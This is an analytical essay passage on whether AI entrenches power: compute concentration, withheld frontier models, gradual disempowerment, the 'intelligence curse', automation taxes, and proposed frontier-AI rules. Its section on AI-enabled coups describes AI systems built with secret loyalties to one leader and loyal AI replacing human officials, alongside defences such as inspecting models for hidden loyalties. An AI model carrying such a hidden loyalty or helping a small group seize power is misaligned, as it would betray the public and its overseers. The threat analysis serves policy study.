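Computing power is the most expensive advantage the leaders have over their rivals. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so a country has to double its purchases just as often to keep its share.

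The leading companies also have models that they do not sell. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Withholding such a model can protect the public, but it also leaves the company with a capability that nobody outside can use or examine. As Raschka acknowledges, unreleased models also mean that estimates of the lag based on public models may be too short.

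The US government has started to decide who gets the newest models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of another at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement.

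Workers' share of national income is a broader measure of who is gaining. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income, according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The full year may be the first below half since records began in 1929. If national income grew from $100 to $104 while workers' share fell from 50 per cent to 49.6, workers' income would rise by 3.2 per cent and all other income, such as profits and rent, by 4.8 per cent. This uneven growth counts as entrenchment, but workers' share had been falling for decades before generative AI, and the figure does not separate the effect of AI from that of older causes such as weaker unions.

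### Rulers who no longer need people

Rich people and large companies usually gain more from a new technology at first. Several writers argue that AI could be different because rulers and owners have always needed workers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, and AI might replace them.

People who refuse orders have sometimes decided who rules. When Communist hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Ordinary people have also gained a claim on the rich by being needed. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments raised top tax rates most where they had mobilised mass armies for the world wars. Voters thought that if poorer families had to send their sons, richer ones should at least pay. Scheve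 and Stasavage expected this argument to lose force as armies came to rely on advanced weapons instead of large numbers of soldiers. Being needed was never enough by itself, though, as enslaved field hands gained nothing from the cotton gin because they could not leave.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) what happens when the need disappears. Their argument has five steps:

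1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better alternative in nearly all of these roles, including making decisions and keeping people company.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use it, since those that keep people in the work will fall behind those that do not.
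4. Once institutions can run without people, the means of steering them weaken too. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and people without wages have little to spend.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Companies that grow rich from AI can buy political influence, for instance, and so prevent the laws that would have redistributed their profits.

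People could therefore permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling and without a sudden technical leap. The third step applies Dafoe's argument about competition to people instead of machines.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the second and third steps in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which raised factory output only after owners had spent decades rebuilding their factories and reorganising work around electric motors. In their account, new models may appear quickly, but useful products follow more slowly, and organisations take longer still to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of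 setting tasks for AI and checking the results, and workers in those jobs can still refuse.

The survey is now old, and some kinds of work have changed much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Programmers have adopted AI agents quickly, and AI developers already use their own models to speed up their research. Hospitals, courts and ministries are more likely to change slowly. But slow change is not necessarily reversible, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss that happens little by little. Slow diffusion gives people more time to notice and respond, though they may not use it.

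The argument is weak on whether they would respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Those people may interrupt it while they still have votes. The American elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, provide some evidence for this. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Newsweek that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

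#### The incentive to invest in people

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses on the incentives of governments and companies. It draws on the resource curse, in which rulers who live on oil or minerals can neglect schools and roads because their income does not depend on a productive population. Drago and Laine argue that AI which replaces labour would put every government in that position. They expect companies to stop hiring beginners first and then replace increasingly senior staff, which they call pyramid replacement. The recent decline in junior hiring resembles the first stage, though it doesn't show that the later ones will follow.

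AI could weaken a state's financial incentive to educate its citizens. If educating someone costs the state $100,000 and raises their earnings by $10,000 a year for 40 years, a tax rate of 30 per cent returns $120,000 to the state. Leaving interest aside, even a selfish government would pay for that. If AI can do most of the work and education adds only $5,000 a year, the state gets back $60,000, less than it spent. A government that cares about its citizens would still pay for the education, and so would one that fears losing an election.

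Institutions matter to this argument. Norway, for example, had a strong democracy before it found oil and has spent the money well. Researchers also disagree about whether resource wealth harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to protect dictators only in the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign companies used to keep. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger from AI depends on who collects the revenue. A government that could tax or seize most of the profits from AI would depend less on its citizens than one that had to bargain with private companies for a share. Where companies keep the profits, it may be the companies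 that people cannot influence.

Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is inevitable. They propose spreading AI that makes people more productive, strengthening democratic institutions in advance, and preventing AI disasters so that fear does not become a reason to centralise control.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a fuller case for the second of these measures in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that higher productivity raises wages only when a technology gives workers new and useful things to do and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Neither condition held for much of early British industrialisation, and real wages hardly rose for decades while output grew. Later factories created many new jobs, and unions and the vote gave workers some power. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the present bias towards replacing workers on the ambitions of technology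 companies, weak unions and taxes.

Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective US tax rate is more than 25 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on software and equipment. Suppose a worker costs $100 for a task before tax and a machine costs $110. At these rates, the worker costs $125 after tax and the machine $115.50, so the company buys the machine although it uses more resources. If both were taxed at the same rate, the company would choose the worker.

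If the machine cost $60 instead, no plausible change in the tax code would save the job. The proposal therefore works best while AI is only slightly cheaper than people. It does answer one objection based on competition, because a tax applies to every company in a country and none of them loses ground to a domestic rival, but it doesn't apply to foreign companies. Acemoglu and Johnson also want subsidies for technology that assists workers, a stronger voice for workers and the break-up of the largest technology companies. Each of these needs political power, which the people who would benefit most may already be losing.

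#### Seizing power with fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how people could gain power much faster, using AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize it, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are most likely to use AI this way, even in established democracies. They identify three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people use and trust. A small group could keep exclusive access to the strongest AI and use it before anyone else had a comparable system.

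The arithmetic of refusal explains why replacing people matters. Suppose that each participant in a plot has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or talking, and that one such person is enough to stop it. The chance that a plot of n people holds together is 0.99^n:

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

Real people do not decide independently. Soldiers often obey because others do, and one refusal can encourage more, as in Moscow. But the table shows how strongly the result depends on the number of people involved, and AI could reduce that number more than any earlier technology.

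Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion is less reassuring here because they exclude military AI from their analysis. A ruler who wants loyal machines may also accept errors that a hospital would not. But armies and ministries would have to replace a great many people before the ruler stopped needing human staff, and until then those staff could still object.

Open models are the strongest response to the danger of exclusive access. If anyone can run a system that was the best in the world three months ago, no small group has a large lead for long. But three months may be long enough for a group that has already prepared a plot, and the real lead could be longer if a developer withholds its best model. Open weights also don't give people the computing power to match a government, and they don't protect against an army's machines being loyal to its commander, who would not need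 better AI than the public has. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent institutions get access to the strongest systems, that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties.

### Rules that the leading companies ask for

The chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, has proposed laws that would cover part of this list. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for five rules for the strongest AI, known as frontier models:

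1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training such a model or begin to use it internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers whom they license, examine the models. The government can block a release or an internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One form would be a wait before a much stronger model could help to build the next. VandeHei and Allen give its length as 60 to 90 days.
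5. The law moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. He argued that the rules impose fixed costs that large laboratories can afford but makers of small specialised models cannot. If complying cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 per cent.

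Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and an article in Lawfare describes bills that apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, the same $10 million is 2 per cent of revenue. The article adds that start-ups doubt such exemptions spare them in practice. A fixed threshold based on computing power can come to cover start-ups as their training runs grow. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks objected in October to a draft bill that counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. He expected this definition to cover much of Silicon Valley eventually. If a start-up's training runs are a tenth of that size and grow 2.5 times a year, the pace at which the world is adding AI computing capacity, they cross the threshold in two and a half years.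 A law could avoid this by raising the threshold as frontier models use more computing power.

The timetable rules work differently, because a waiting period hurts the leading company most. Kimi is about three months behind the best closed models, so if the leader had to wait 90 days, an open model of similar strength would appear at about the time the leader could begin research with its own. The leader could still sell its model in the meantime, but it would lose much of its head start in using it. The effect of the fifth rule depends on its design. On the index that Raschka used, the leading closed model scored 368 and Kimi 337. A law that let every company advance by the same amount each year would preserve that 31-point gap, while a single ceiling for everybody would let followers catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something closer to a ceiling, in which companies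 would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

The charge of capture therefore fits the audits better than the speed limits. Critics of Amodei have also questioned whether he should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to go public. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is too kind a word, since large companies created these rules and have no need to capture them. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for other companies works better when it leads the industry, but that leading also speeds the industry up.

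Amodei's own proposals could shift power towards governments as well as companies. An administration that can block a model can also use that power to favour friends or punish critics, and heads of state are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Internationally, his plan is meant to entrench the American lead over China while American companies slow down. He wants to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China, block its remote use of data centres, and protect the models from theft and copying.

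Narayanan and Kapoor reject the general approach of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that this concentrates power and makes society depend on a few companies not failing. They would rather strengthen defences, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws. The Firefox case partly supports them, since the attacks worked because fixes were public before they reached users' computers. Faster updates would have helped regardless of who held the model. An equivalent defence is harder to identify for biological weapons, which Amodei's tests would also cover.

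By December 2026 none of this was law. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed that federal safety rules override state rules on the matters they cover. California and New York have their own transparency laws. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on its successors, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. Democratic leaders have promised to make AI a priority when they take over Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed.
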